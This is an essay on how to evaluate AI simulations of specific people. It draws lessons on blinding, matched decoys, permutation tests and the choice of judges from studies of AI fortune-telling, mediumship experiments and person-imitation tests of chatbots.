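A fortune-telling chatbot can seem accurate even though it has no valid way of finding the answer. The user enters a date and time of birth, or the names of some tarot cards, and asks a question, such as whether an ex-boyfriend will call. The chatbot can't work that out from a birth date or a card. If the reading seems right, the reason must be general statements, good guesses, other things the user has typed, or the way the user interprets the reading.

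For *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from the social media platform Xiaohongshu about fortune-telling with DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. They also interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. They used a language model to classify the comments, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human coders' labels on a sample of 224. About 43% of the posts and comments expressed belief in the readings, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear.

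Believers often pointed to matches with their own lives. One student asked DeepSeek about a career, and it suggested finance and social media. The student was studying financial management and handled new media for the student council. The comment does not give the full prompt, so readers cannot tell whether the student had mentioned either subject first.

One interviewee said DeepSeek was "incredibly accurate" about her boyfriend's traffic fines. He drew tarot cards and asked it to interpret them. Sometimes it told him he wouldn't get a ticket, sometimes that he definitely would, and sometimes that the police might have seen him but were too lazy to write one. If no ticket arrived, the last answer fit the outcome whether or not an officer had seen him.

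Some users called a reading wrong when a prediction failed, for example when a job offer had not arrived by the predicted date. Others blamed DeepSeek for miscalculating their birth chart, rather than blaming fortune-telling itself, or advised each other to improve the prompt or try another model. A builder whose simulation fails can make similar excuses, and they may be true, since a better prompt can improve a simulation. But the builder should then run a new test with the better prompt and keep the old test's failure on record.

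Users also ran their own checks. Some asked the same question in two separate chats and reasonably lost faith when the answers differed, since contradictory answers can't both be right. Others were reassured when several models agreed, but this is weaker evidence because models trained on similar texts may produce the same general statements.

The share of believers does not measure how often readings seem accurate. Li and colleagues note that people uninterested in fortune-telling rarely comment on such posts, and that users have more reason to write about a reading that seems remarkably accurate than about one that seems wrong. If one reading in five seems right, and impressed users are five times as likely to post as disappointed ones, five out of every nine posts will praise the reading. Li and colleagues attribute the apparent accuracy largely to the Barnum effect and to people remembering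 what confirms their beliefs. Their material fits this explanation, but they observed people who had chosen to take part and did not run an experiment that could separate the causes.

*Re-Tell the Fortune so I Can Believe It* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews with 22 users of AI fortune-telling and on 1,842 posts and other contributions collected from online communities over three weeks in March 2025. Some users kept asking until they liked the answer. A 52-year-old business manager said that when a result didn't satisfy him, he would "make it tell again and again until I'm happy with it", and another user repeated a question until the answer felt right. People in the communities also backed up each other's readings. When one user responded to a favourable horoscope by declaring that they would pass an exam, others declared that they would pass theirs.

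Not all the interviewees found the readings personal, and several complained that replies seemed to follow a template or were always encouraging. But two praised AI for being more neutral than a human fortune-teller, who might tell clients what they want to hear. A user who rejects every unwelcome answer loses that advantage. If each reply has a one-in-five chance of feeling right, a user who tries five times has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one that feels right. The sample was small and mostly young, and only six of the 22 used these tools every week, so the interviews show that some people reject unwelcome answers and try again, but not how common this is.

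### Excluding what the judge supplied

An evaluator can prevent this feedback by writing the questions in advance, keeping the simulation's first reply to each, and only then showing the replies to the judge. Wiseman and O'Keeffe similarly recommend that mediums receive no verbal response from the sitter during a reading. The questions also must not include details that the simulation should produce itself. "What do you remember about our holidays?" is suitable, but "What do you remember about the caravan at Tenby?" supplies the caravan and the town.

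Simulations meant for conversation have to be tested in one. The evaluator can keep the whole transcript, break it into separate facts, and find the first mention of each. The score excludes any fact the judge introduced, however well the simulation expresses it later, and anything that follows directly from what the judge said. If the judge corrects a mistake the simulation made, only the mistake counts toward the score. A judge who also wrote the description in the simulation's prompt has introduced everything in that description too.

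The chat between Irene's grandson and her chatbot contains eight facts:

| Fact | Who introduced it | Correct? | Counts towards the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They spent summers by the sea | Chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| They stayed in a caravan at Tenby | Grandson | Yes | No |
| Grandad burned the sausages | Grandson | Yes | No |
| Irene's sister came too | Chatbot | No | Yes |
| The grandson learned to swim there | Chatbot | No | Yes |
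| Irene's sister hated camping | Grandson | Yes | No |
| He learned to swim at the baths | Grandson | Yes | No |
| Irene kept Welsh cakes in a tin under the bunk | Chatbot | Yes | Yes |

Without the rule, the chatbot gets six of the eight facts right, or 75%. If the grandson forgets the two mistakes because the chatbot accepted his corrections, he will remember six out of six. Under the rule, which excludes his own facts, the score is two out of four. Four facts are far too few to judge a system by. The two correct ones are also not equally impressive, since many Welsh families spend their summers by the sea but very few keep Welsh cakes under a bunk.

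Both methods still leave the judge free to interpret what remains. Hyman discusses a reading in which a medium mentioned "some type of father image", the month of May, a "Big H" and a name with the sounds H and N. The sitter recognised her late husband Henry, a big man who had died in May. Hyman found that the same words fitted his own father, who was big and had the surname Hyman. Something notable must also have happened to his father in May, as it must have to everyone.

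## Comparing a simulation with decoys under blind conditions

The "Big H" reading comes from *The Afterlife Experiments* (2002), in which Gary Schwartz, a psychologist at the University of Arizona, describes his tests of well-known mediums. Going back over the reading can't show whether the medium was describing the sitter's husband. A blind comparison with decoys is a better test, because if a medium has picked up something specific to one sitter, that sitter should prefer the reading to the decoys.

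### High ratings without a fair comparison

Schwartz's team published two experiments in 2001. In the first, which the American television network HBO funded and filmed, five mediums gave readings to a 46-year-old woman, and two of them also gave readings to a 54-year-old woman. An opaque screen separated each medium from the sitter, who answered the medium's questions with yes or no. A few months later, both women rated each statement from -3 (definitely an error) to +3 (definitely correct). Wiseman and O'Keeffe report that the women gave the top mark to 83% and 77% of the statements. In the second experiment, the younger woman sat six feet behind two of the same mediums and stayed silent for the first part of each reading. She later marked 82% of the statements definitely correct.

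Both women knew the readings were theirs. Each had also lost at least six people in the previous ten years, so she had many lives in which to look for a match.

The team tried to find out how accurate guesses would be by turning 70 statements from the younger woman's readings into questions and giving them to 68 undergraduates, along with a photograph of her. The students answered 36% of the questions correctly on average, and the team concluded that the mediums could not have been guessing.

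But the students had a much harder task. If a medium said, "Your son was very good with his hands," the sitter could think of the model aeroplanes he had built and mark the statement correct. The students were asked "Who was very good with his hands?" and had to answer that it was the sitter's son. Wiseman and O'Keeffe compare this to letting one archer shoot, drawing a target around the arrow, and then asking other archers to hit the same bullseye.

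Hyman adds that the mediums' score depended entirely on the sitter's judgment, while the students' score did not depend on it at all. A sitter can match "May" to almost any event, but a student who has to name the month the husband died has about one chance in 12. The 36% figure therefore reflects how hard the questions were, and nobody measured how the sitter would have rated a reading that contained no information about her.

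A company could make the same mistake with simulations. Suppose its customers rate their own digital twins 83% accurate, while strangers who see a customer's photograph can answer only 36% of questions about that customer. We would learn very little about the twins from this gap. To interpret the 83%, the company would need to have customers rate somebody else's twin while believing it might be their own.

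### Two transcripts for each sitter

Schwartz's team later ran a test of this kind with the medium Laurie Campbell and six sitters. Campbell gave the readings in Arizona while the sitters were at home in other parts of the country. Each sitter received two transcripts by post, one from their own reading and one from another sitter's. They scored each item as a hit, a miss or unsure, and circled any statement that seemed remarkably right, which the researchers called a "dazzle shot". Finally, they chose the transcript they thought was theirs.

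Four of the six sitters chose correctly. Guessing would give three correct choices on average, and four or more about a third of the time. The sitters also did not find significantly more hits or dazzle shots in their own transcripts.

The team nevertheless described the outcome as "breathtaking" because of one sitter, George Dalzell, whom Campbell had impressed in an earlier test without full blinding. He chose his own transcript and circled nine dazzle shots in it and none in the other. Hyman thinks luck and bias explain this. Dalzell had an even chance of choosing correctly, and once he had chosen, he would read that transcript generously and the other strictly. He also had a clue in the openings, because his own transcript began with the presence of a male and the decoy with a woman's energy. Dalzell hoped to hear from his late partner Michael and wrote that he was impressed by the correct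 gender, although the name Michael appeared in the decoy.

In *How Not To Review Mediumship Research* (2003), Schwartz replied that the study was small and exploratory and that Hyman had ignored earlier double-blind work. He argued that the same success rate with 25 sitters would be statistically significant, since luck alone would produce a result at least that good less than 1% of the time (*p* < 0.01). He also thought some sitters might consistently get better readings than others, in which case Dalzell's second success deserved attention.

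Hyman corrected the arithmetic, showing that 17 correct choices out of 25 would give a *p* of 0.054. More importantly, the argument relies on a true success rate of two in three, but a rate of one in two would also often produce four correct choices out of six. Schwartz may be right that sitters differ, but to show it he would have needed to name the promising sitters in advance and test them again with new readings.

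Hyman also suggested a better design, in which every sitter rates all six readings. When each sitter sees only two, the result depends on which decoy they receive. If every sitter rates all six, researchers can also see which readings appeal to people in general.

### Five mediums and five sitters who never met

*Testing alleged mediumship* (O'Keeffe and Wiseman, 2005) describes an experiment with this fuller design. O'Keeffe's doctoral thesis, *Assessing the Content of Advice from Practitioners Claiming Paranormal Ability* (2004), gives the most detailed account. He recruited five mediums from a list supplied by the Spiritualists' National Union, a British body that certifies mediums, and all five agreed to the procedure beforehand. The five sitters were men aged 25 to 30 who worked or studied in different parts of the University of Hertfordshire, and none knew who the others were.

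Each medium came on a different day and gave five readings, each in a one-hour slot. The sitters took turns in a separate soundproofed room, wearing headphones. One experimenter stayed with the medium and never learned which sitter was present, while a second met the sitters and kept the timetable. During the sessions, the two experimenters communicated only by coded text messages. The sitters' slots rotated from day to day, because a sitter who always came in the morning could have recognised his reading from a remark about the morning.

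O'Keeffe then split the transcripts into statements. He kept connected details together, so an uncle with a tattoo, a moustache and a limp counted as one statement instead of four. Every sitter rated all 1,165 statements from the 25 readings on a seven-point scale, without knowing which sitter each statement was for.

The table compares the total that the sitters awarded to their own readings with the average total they would have awarded if each medium's five readings had been distributed among them at random.

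| Medium | Total for own readings | Average for random dealing | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 787 | 902 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 1,373 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 78 | 71 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 356 | 392 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 1,469 | 1,499 | 0.60 |
| All five | 4,130 | 4,238 | 0.70 |

Three mediums did worse than chance, and the other two did only slightly better. One sitter gave the fourth medium's 28 statements intended for him an average rating of 3.1 out of 7, but gave the 26 intended for another man an average of 5.6. He would probably have been impressed by the other man's reading if it had been presented as his own.

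In *Testing mediums*, an account of the study for the British Psychological Society, Jarrett (2005) notes that some statements got high ratings no matter whom they were meant for. These tended to be general, such as "Yes, a relative. Is it a man?" In an ordinary sitting, they would all have counted in the medium's favour.

An earlier study of tarot cards gave a similar result. According to O'Keeffe, Susan Blackmore found in 1983 that people rated her readings as highly accurate when she gave them face to face. When she asked people to pick their own reading from a set, they couldn't, and tended to choose the most general ones.

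### Blind tests that favoured the mediums

Other researchers have obtained positive results using blind judging and decoys. In *Anomalous Information Reception by Research Mediums Demonstrated Using a Novel Triple-Blind Protocol* (2007), Julie Beischel and Schwartz tested eight mediums they had screened beforehand. The mediums gave readings by telephone and knew only the first name of the dead person. An experimenter who knew nothing about that person took the sitter's place on the line. The real sitters, eight University of Arizona students, then compared their own transcripts with decoys and chose their own in 13 of 16 choices (81%).

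This is a strong result, and the blinding was much better than in Schwartz's first experiments, but the choice of decoys is a weakness. Half the students had lost a parent and half had lost a friend of about their own age. The researchers paired each dead parent with a dead friend of the same sex, to make the two readings easy to tell apart. Names go in and out of fashion, so a medium who hears "Linda" may picture a middle-aged woman and one who hears "Ashley" a young one. Either medium could do this without knowing anything else about the dead woman, or even noticing that she was guessing from the name.

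In *Madness in the Method*, Battista, Gauvrit and LeBel (2015) call this one of the most rigorous studies of mediums to date but argue that its flaws are fatal. They object that Beischel and Schwartz misapplied both statistical tests (the *t*-test on the ratings and the binomial test on the choices) and did not test the item-by-item ratings.

The binomial test treats each choice as a separate coin toss. But eight students made the 16 choices, and the two students in a pair read the same transcripts. If one transcript sounds like somebody's mother, both students are likely to choose correctly, so two successes may reflect a single lucky guess by the medium. In small studies, this makes a large difference. By luck alone, at least 14 successes in 16 separate choices would happen about once in 480 attempts. If each pair of linked choices counts as one, at least seven successes in eight would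 happen about once in 28 attempts.

Battista and his co-authors also criticise researcher degrees of freedom, the decisions that researchers can make after seeing their data, such as which score to emphasise or which readings to leave out. For example, even an honest team that tries three unrelated measures, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, has a 14% risk of getting at least one.

A larger study by Beischel's team, *Anomalous information reception by research mediums under blinded conditions II* (2015), partly meets these objections. Twenty mediums took part in 86 readings, and the researchers did analyse individual items. Beischel, Rock and colleagues (2021) report in *Survival Psi and Somatic Psi* that 38 of 58 sitters chose their own reading over a decoy (*p* = 0.01). That is 65.5%, close to Schwartz's four out of six, but from nearly ten times as many choices.

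The item scores are harder to interpret. In 31 readings, sitters found slightly more hits and slightly fewer misses among the items intended for them. The test also treated 2,474 items as independent, although a medium who correctly describes an old man will probably also be right about his grey hair and bad knees. The analyses covered 27, 31 or 58 readings, which leaves some room for the flexibility that worried Battista and his co-authors, unless the team set all these numbers in advance.

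Emily Kelly of the University of Virginia got no significant result in her first attempt, with four mediums and 12 sitters. She then changed the procedure. According to her report for the Bial Foundation, *Investigation of Mediums Who Claim to Give Information about Deceased Persons*, she sent the mediums photographs of the dead, shared the role of proxy with a colleague, and had sitters judge whole transcripts instead of single items. Each sitter received six transcripts, their own and five decoys. Of the 37 sitters who returned their ratings, 14 ranked their own transcript first, compared with about six expected by chance. The probability of getting a set of rankings this good by chance was below 0.00003.

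The photographs make these impressive figures harder to interpret. A photograph shows sex, approximate age and a good deal about background. The Daily Grail, a website that covers the paranormal, reports that the researchers removed physical descriptions from the transcripts, but it is harder to remove what a medium has inferred from a photograph. One medium remarked that the hair "I see here in the photo" was gone and suggested cancer. The girl in the photo had died of cancer, but a photograph of somebody who died young would lead many people to think of cancer or an accident. And because Kelly introduced the photographs and the new ranking method together, we can't tell from the study which of them improved the results.

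Much of the success also came from one medium, whose six sitters all ranked their own transcripts first. Among the other mediums' 31 sitters, about eight did so, and about five would be expected to by chance. It would have been worth retesting the one successful medium with new sitters and no photographs.

Rock and Storm, who are sympathetic to this research, cite several positive blinded studies and consider O'Keeffe and Wiseman's experiment flawed. That experiment was small enough to miss a modest ability. Taken together, the positive results are too good to attribute to Barnum statements alone, since those would help the decoys equally in a blind comparison. But names, photographs and flexible analysis offer ordinary explanations, which the researchers could have ruled out but didn't. The Psi Encyclopedia's *Modern Mental Mediumship Research (Overview)* itself acknowledges that accurate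 readings would not show where the information comes from.

If 38 of 58 judges chose the right simulation, an evaluator would have to ask whether they had recognised the person or only a first name and an approximate age.

### Who must not know what

O'Keeffe and Wiseman suggest using their method to test non-paranormal claims in clinical, occupational and forensic work. It suits simulations well, although a simulation, unlike a medium, is meant to have information about the target. But several people must not find out which output belongs to which target.

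| Person | Risk if they know which output is whose |
|---|---|
| Judge | Reads their own simulation generously and the decoys strictly |
| Person who presents the outputs | Gives hints by tone, expression or timing |
| Person who edits the outputs | Tidies up the real one or leaves its best details in |
| Person who analyses the ratings | Picks the measure or the exclusions that favour the real one |

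Beischel likewise asks researchers to blind the medium, the rater and the experimenter, according to the Psi Encyclopedia. Some writers count more levels of blinding, and the Society for Psychical Research describes her 2015 study as having five. The number of levels matters less than whether anyone who knows the answer can communicate with someone who doesn't. In Schwartz's six-sitter test, the research coordinator knew who each sitter was and telephoned both Campbell and the sitter just before the reading.

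The earlier double-blind work that Schwartz cited in his defence had a bigger flaw. The medium Susy Smith made drawings for four dead people and one control drawing, and Campbell had to match them to the right sources while Smith was in the room. Campbell matched one of the five correctly, then saw a summary of her own comments, tried again and matched all five. Hyman points out that Smith knew the answers and could have reacted to each choice, and that the report gives no reason for the second attempt.

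Blinding is easier with simulations than with mediums because a computer can put the same written questions to every simulation, label the outputs with random codes, show them to each judge in a different order, and keep the list of codes locked until all the ratings are in. The builder knows which system is which, so the builder should hand over the finished systems and have no contact with the judges. The builder also shouldn't choose which replies the judges see. If a system writes five answers to each question and the builder picks the one that sounds most like the target, the judges are partly rating the builder's knowledge of the target.

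### Choosing and editing decoys

If Irene's grandson compared the chatbot built from her messages with one built from the emails of a 30-year-old lawyer in Texas, he would identify hers within a line or two. So would anyone who knew that Irene was an elderly woman from Swansea, and a chatbot given only those facts about her could pass this test.

A useful decoy resembles the target in every respect for which the simulation should get no credit. This usually means age, sex, region, education, type of work and the judge's relationship to the target. For Irene, the evaluator might recruit the families of three other retired women from South Wales who had worked in schools and had grandchildren. The same model should run all four simulations, with about the same amount of data and the same limit on reply length. Each simulation can then be the real one for its own family and a decoy for the other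 three. If the grandson can tell Irene's chatbot from the Texan's but not from another Swansea grandmother's, the simulation has captured little beyond her background.

Even well-matched outputs contain giveaways, which can count against a description as well as for it. In an earlier experiment by O'Keeffe, a psychic held objects belonging to five men and described the owners. One of the readings contained the word "lady", and at least four of the men ranked it last, presumably because they were not women. They could do so without considering the rest of the reading.

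Before the judges see any output, someone who doesn't know which judge belongs to which target should remove names, addresses, dates and other identifying facts, using the same written rules for every transcript. "Tenby" might become "a seaside town", and the chatbot should not greet the grandson by name.

Cutting a detail such as Irene's biscuit tin under the bunk can also remove evidence of fidelity. But if the tin stays in, her grandson will recognise the transcript at once and may then rate everything else generously, much as Dalzell seems to have done. It is better to check such facts separately and use the blind comparison for what remains, such as her opinions, her humour or the way she gives advice.

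Style needs a similar decision. If the builder claims that the chatbot writes like Irene, "cariad" and "Tara x" should stay. If the builder claims that it would advise her grandson as she would have, an editor should rewrite all four chatbots' advice in plain, neutral prose. Otherwise the grandson may choose the right chatbot only because of its sign-off.

Judges should not know who the other targets are. If four friends each judge simulations of all four, anyone who recognises the other three can find their own by elimination, even if it is a poor likeness. Parapsychologists call a related problem the stacking effect, in which judges share knowledge or characteristics, so their ratings are not independent. O'Keeffe raises this problem with experiments by Archie Roy and Tricia Robertson, who chose the intended recipient at random from a group seated together and had everyone tick the statements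 that applied to them. The recipients accepted more statements than the others did, but the group members could see one another. If only one of them had short hair, everyone could tell who a remark about short hair was likely to fit.

After the judges submit their ratings, the evaluator can ask each of them which output they thought was the real one, and why. An answer such as "it mentioned the baths" shows that the editor missed a clue.

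### Testing whether the judges did better than luck

Suppose that four people, A to D, each rate all four simulations from 1 to 7 without knowing which is which. Simulation a represents A, simulation b represents B, and so on.

| Judge | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **6** | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| B | 6 | **6** | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 6 | **6** | 6 |
| D | 6 | 5 | 6 | **6** |

Suppose all of a company's customers rate their own simulations 6 out of 7 in a blind test, but also give many of the decoys a 6. The company could still truthfully advertise that every customer rated their simulation 6 or higher in a blind test.

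A permutation test takes this into account. It compares the total that the judges gave their own simulations, 6 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 24, with the totals from every possible way of assigning one simulation to each judge. Four simulations can be assigned to four judges in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. (O'Keeffe had five readings from each medium, which could be assigned in 120 ways.) The *p*-value is the share of possible assignments with a total at least as high as the real one.

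In this example, six of the 24 assignments reach a total of 24. In one of them, the total is just as high even though nobody has their own simulation (A gets c, B gets d, C gets b and D gets a). The *p*-value is 6/24, or 0.25. If the simulations had nothing to do with their targets, a result this good would turn up a quarter of the time.

If the judges had instead given every decoy a 5, and the customers' ratings of their own twins had stayed the same, only the correct assignment would reach 24, and *p* would be 1/24, or about 0.04.

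Generous judges and popular simulations don't bias the test, because every assignment uses one rating from each judge and one for each simulation. If A added a point to every rating, all 24 totals would rise by one and *p* would stay at 0.25. The same would happen if simulation c were so charming that every judge gave it an extra point. Charm could help a simulation only if it raised the rating from the simulation's own target more than the ratings from the other judges.

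The test does not show why judges prefer their own simulations. If simulation a is the only one of a woman and A is the only female judge, *p* may be small simply because the simulation mentions being a mother.

A *p* of 0.25 also doesn't prove that the simulations are generic. These judges used only two points of a seven-point scale, which left little room to show a preference. The evaluator could have asked them to rank the four simulations from most to least like themselves, as Kelly's sitters ranked their transcripts. A judge who thought two simulations were quite good would then have had to decide which was better.

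## Choosing who judges and what the simulation is compared with

Blinding and well-matched decoys stop judges from favouring the target's simulation for reasons other than its accuracy, but they don't make judges better at recognising the target. Suppose the judge is a neighbour who said little more than good morning to Irene for twenty years. The neighbour might rank the four Swansea grandmothers in any order, so an excellent chatbot would look no better than a generic one. If the neighbour instead had to tell the chatbot's replies from Irene's own messages and couldn't, even a generic chatbot would look perfect.

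### What each kind of judge knows

| Judge | What the judge knows | How the judge can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The target | Private opinions, memories and reasons | Accepts flattering or general output, and may remember writing the real answers |
| An acquaintance | How the target talks and behaves in their company | Relies on familiar phrases, and may know only one side of the target |
| A stranger | Only what the evaluator supplies | Chooses whatever is typical of such a person |
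| A language model | What the evaluator supplies, plus general knowledge from its training | Makes the stranger's mistake, and may favour text from related models |

Only the target can say whether a simulation is right about an opinion they have never voiced. But targets can't easily judge their own replies blind, because they may remember writing them. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) cites research that found people's ratings of their own personality agree only partly with other people's ratings of them, and that the agreement depends on how easily others can observe the trait. A man probably knows better than his colleagues how much he worries, while they may know better how often he interrupts. It would make sense to ask him whether the simulation worries as much as he does, and to ask his colleagues whether it interrupts as often.

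### Showing friends and strangers the same replies

The Individual Turing Test (Guo and colleagues, March 2026) shows how much the choice of judge matters. A volunteer answered 60 prompts. Half were everyday chat, such as "What news did you see recently?", and half asked about lasting opinions and preferences. Five simulations built from the volunteer's ten-year archive answered the same prompts. Judges saw all the replies in shuffled order and ranked them from most to least plausible.

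Seven of the judges had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years. The researchers excluded immediate relatives. The other five judges were strangers, who received a basic profile of the volunteer's education, work experience and demographics.

The simulation that strangers chose more often than the real replies was a general model that looked up stored memories, with no fine-tuning (*p* = 0.00000005). Friends chose the real replies more often than even the best simulation, which combined memories with fine-tuning (*p* = 0.006). The tests behind these *p*-values treat every comparison as independent, although only a few people made all the comparisons. They show that these five strangers had a consistent preference, but another five might not share it.

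One prompt asked whether the volunteer preferred big cities or the slower pace of smaller ones. The volunteer chose big cities, for the variety of people there. The strangers' favourite simulation also leaned towards big cities, but added that it sometimes wanted to enjoy "the quiet of a small town". Like Forer's line about being sociable at some times and reserved at others, this answer covers both possibilities. A single reply can't explain why the strangers preferred this simulation, but nothing in a basic profile would contradict such an answer, whereas a friend might remember the volunteer complaining about small towns.

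The study simulated only one person, and all the simulations ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far smaller than the leading models of 2026. The friends might not do as well against a stronger system. The difference between friends and strangers is more informative, because both groups judged the same systems.

### When friends cannot recognise a friend

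Wellyanto and colleagues published the Personal Imitation Game in November 2026. Ten groups of three human friends first took turns as judge, real friend and impostor. If the judge guessed correctly, the judge and the real friend earned $5 each. Otherwise, the impostor earned $10. Players had up to ten minutes and had to stick to the set topic, so nobody could ask questions such as "What did I give you for your birthday last year?"

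The judges picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not significantly better than tossing a coin (*p* = 0.58). Their average confidence was much higher, at 86% among those who guessed correctly and 72% among those who guessed wrongly.

Close friendship didn't reliably help judges identify the real friend, perhaps because it also helps the impostor. Of the three closest groups, two identified the real friend in every round and one never did. Each group had only three rounds, so these results could easily be luck.

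The all-human rounds can serve as a positive control, a comparison that capable judges should get right. Suppose judges choose their friend over a simulation 55% of the time. If they choose the friend over a human impostor 90% of the time, they can clearly recognise their friend, and the simulation is impressive. If they choose the friend over the impostor only 55% of the time as well, the simulation has done no better than the impostor. The judges may be unable to recognise their friend under those conditions, in which case almost any fluent imitation would pass.

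In the all-human rounds, the set topics gave the judges little to go on, and the impostors knew the target and had a reason to try hard. The weak result therefore doesn't prove that people are bad at recognising their friends, but it does limit what an AI system's success in the same game can show.

The researchers then had their AI system imitate the paper's lead author in front of 20 of his friends, who had known him for two to 13 years. They did not tell the friends that an AI was playing. In ten rounds the author was absent, and the judge chose between the AI and a friend imitating him. The judges took the AI for the author seven times. In another 20 rounds the AI played against the author himself, and the judges correctly chose him 13 times.

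Wellyanto and colleagues point out that beating a human impostor, beating the target and being indistinguishable from the target are three different claims. The seven wins out of ten are relevant only to the first, and chance alone would produce at least seven about one time in six. The 13 correct choices out of 20 don't establish whether friends can tell the author from the AI. The author was also at a disadvantage because he answered two chats at once, while a separate copy of the AI handled each chat.

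Afterwards, judges described what had made them suspicious. Several thought the AI overdid the author's habits. It used too many emojis, repeated "Yo bruh" in the same format three times, and wrote "let's gooooo" early in the conversation when the author tends to save it for the end. One judge had called the other player incompetent and got no reaction, although the real author "would've pushed back". Another identified the author because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't take it up.

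Five of the seven judges who chose the AI over the author said they had relied on writing style. Familiar phrases can therefore mislead people who know the target well, so an evaluator who wants to test opinions or memories should choose topics that prompt the simulation to express them.

### Two earlier tests

In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), 114 people held three-minute chats with someone they knew or with an AI imitating that person. The study had 12 of these targets. After each chat, the judge decided whether the partner was the person or the AI, then learned the answer. The researchers matched the AI's typing speed to the target's and added random pauses so that speed alone would not reveal the AI.

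The real people passed as themselves in only 71% of their chats. The best simulation, a small Llama model fine-tuned on the target's messages, with a memory system that summarised years of events, passed in 44%. Among the larger models that received only a prompt and memories, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 25%, while GPT-4o passed in 5%. The best simulation's failures may not all be due to a poor likeness, since the real people also failed in 29% of their chats.

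Judges who texted the target often, and those with more experience of AI, were better at telling the simulation from the target. Even close friends and siblings struggled if they seldom texted the target. When recruiting judges for a text-based simulation, it therefore helps to ask how often they write to the target as well as how close they are.

Some judges identified the AI by asking about current events, such as the recent Super Bowl half-time show, or about the target's surroundings. These questions showed that the program lacked up-to-date information, but not whether it had the target's opinions or character right. Judges also often recognized the prompted models because they sounded too polished or enthusiastic. A judge who has to decide between "human" and "AI" can reject a simulation for such reasons even if everything it says about the target is true.

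An earlier study, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), did not use live chat. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. They kept four of the model's answers to each question without choosing the best ones. Participants then had to identify Dennett's answer among the five.

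Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing but below the 80% that the researchers had predicted. Readers of a philosophy blog succeeded 48% of the time, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. But the ordinary participants had a different task. The researchers asked them only which answer came from a real human philosopher, so knowing Dennett's work would have helped them little if they didn't know he was that philosopher.

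On two questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. On two others, Dennett revealed which answer was his by using people's first names. How often the experts picked his answers therefore depended partly on these names, which an editor could have removed.

Dennett later wished he had added something to one of his answers. The real answer in such a test is only one of those the target might have given, so a simulation can differ from it and still be faithful. Brunet argues that over long periods a clone should match the range and likelihood of a person's possible responses, but need not reproduce one particular course of events. An evaluator can't observe that whole range, but can at least collect several real answers to similar questions before deciding that a simulated one is out of character.

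### Measuring how well judges tell the difference

Brunet's distinguishing advantage, |2 × accuracy − 1|, puts some of these results on a common scale. In the Personal Imitation Game, friends choosing between the lead author and the AI had an accuracy of 13/20, or 0.65. Their advantage was |2 × 0.65 − 1| = 0.30, so the AI scored 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.

In the study by Shi and colleagues, judges met one partner at a time, so their accuracy depends on the share of partners who were real. If half were, a judge facing the best simulation would correctly identify 71% of the real people and 56% of the simulated ones, for an overall accuracy of 63%. The advantage is then 0.26, which equals the gap between the two pass rates before they are rounded to 0.71 and 0.44.

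| Who tried to pass as the target | Source | Judges' accuracy | Advantage | Imitator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human friend | Wellyanto and colleagues | 57% | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| AI using retrieved messages | Wellyanto and colleagues | 65% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned Llama with memories | Shi and colleagues | 63% | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| Prompted Claude with memories | Shi and colleagues | 73% | 0.46 | 0.54 |

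The human friends' score of 0.87 does not mean they were 87% identical to the people they imitated, and a simulation's score should not be read that way either.

The table also doesn't show that the fine-tuned Llama was a better likeness than the AI imitating the author. The two studies had different targets, judges, topics and time limits, and the scores are imprecise. The judges' true accuracy against the AI could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the AI's score could be anywhere from 0.36 to 1. Luck also lowers scores on average, because the formula treats accuracy above and below 50% the same way. Someone who guesses by tossing a coin in each of 20 rounds will have an average advantage of 0.18, so even a perfect clone would score only 0.82 on average.

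Averaging over judges can also hide the result for the judge who matters most. Suppose nine strangers do no better than chance and the target's wife is right every time. The average advantage is 0.1, which gives the clone a score of 0.9, but its score against the wife is 0. Brunet suggests reporting either the average or the score against the best judge, depending on the purpose. The average might be enough for a chatbot that answers fan mail, but a company that wants to know whether a clone could deceive a family should use the score against the best judge.

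### Language models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many researchers ask a language model to rate simulations. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can work out who is speaking, which a judge should be able to do before rating a simulation. Each item contained a line from a known character and a reply from an unknown one. The model received profiles of several candidates, usually four, and estimated how likely each was to have given the reply. The dialogue came from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject to people of different ages.

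The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right speaker in 68.8% of cases, and most other models scored between 40% and 60%. Twenty university students averaged 90.8%.

In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, then rephrases the thought aloud. The reply tells Harry that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A later version of Gemini gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron 10%, because the reply's measured tone seemed more like hers. It gave more weight to style than to the clue in Harry's thoughts that he was talking to Ron. Some human judges made a similar mistake when they took a machine for their friend.

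The gap of 22 points is not a fair measure of how much better people are. The researchers kept only items on which another model, Qwen-max, assigned the right answer a probability of 50% or less. They then tested the students on items that a third model, DeepSeek-R1, had got wrong with high confidence. Items that models get wrong can be easy for people, and Zhou and colleagues say that many of these were. The results still show that models make mistakes that people seldom make. They date from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so an evaluator should run a similar check on whichever model will do the judging. The evaluator should have a good reason for choosing a model specially trained for role-play, since two such models did worse on this test than the general models they came from.

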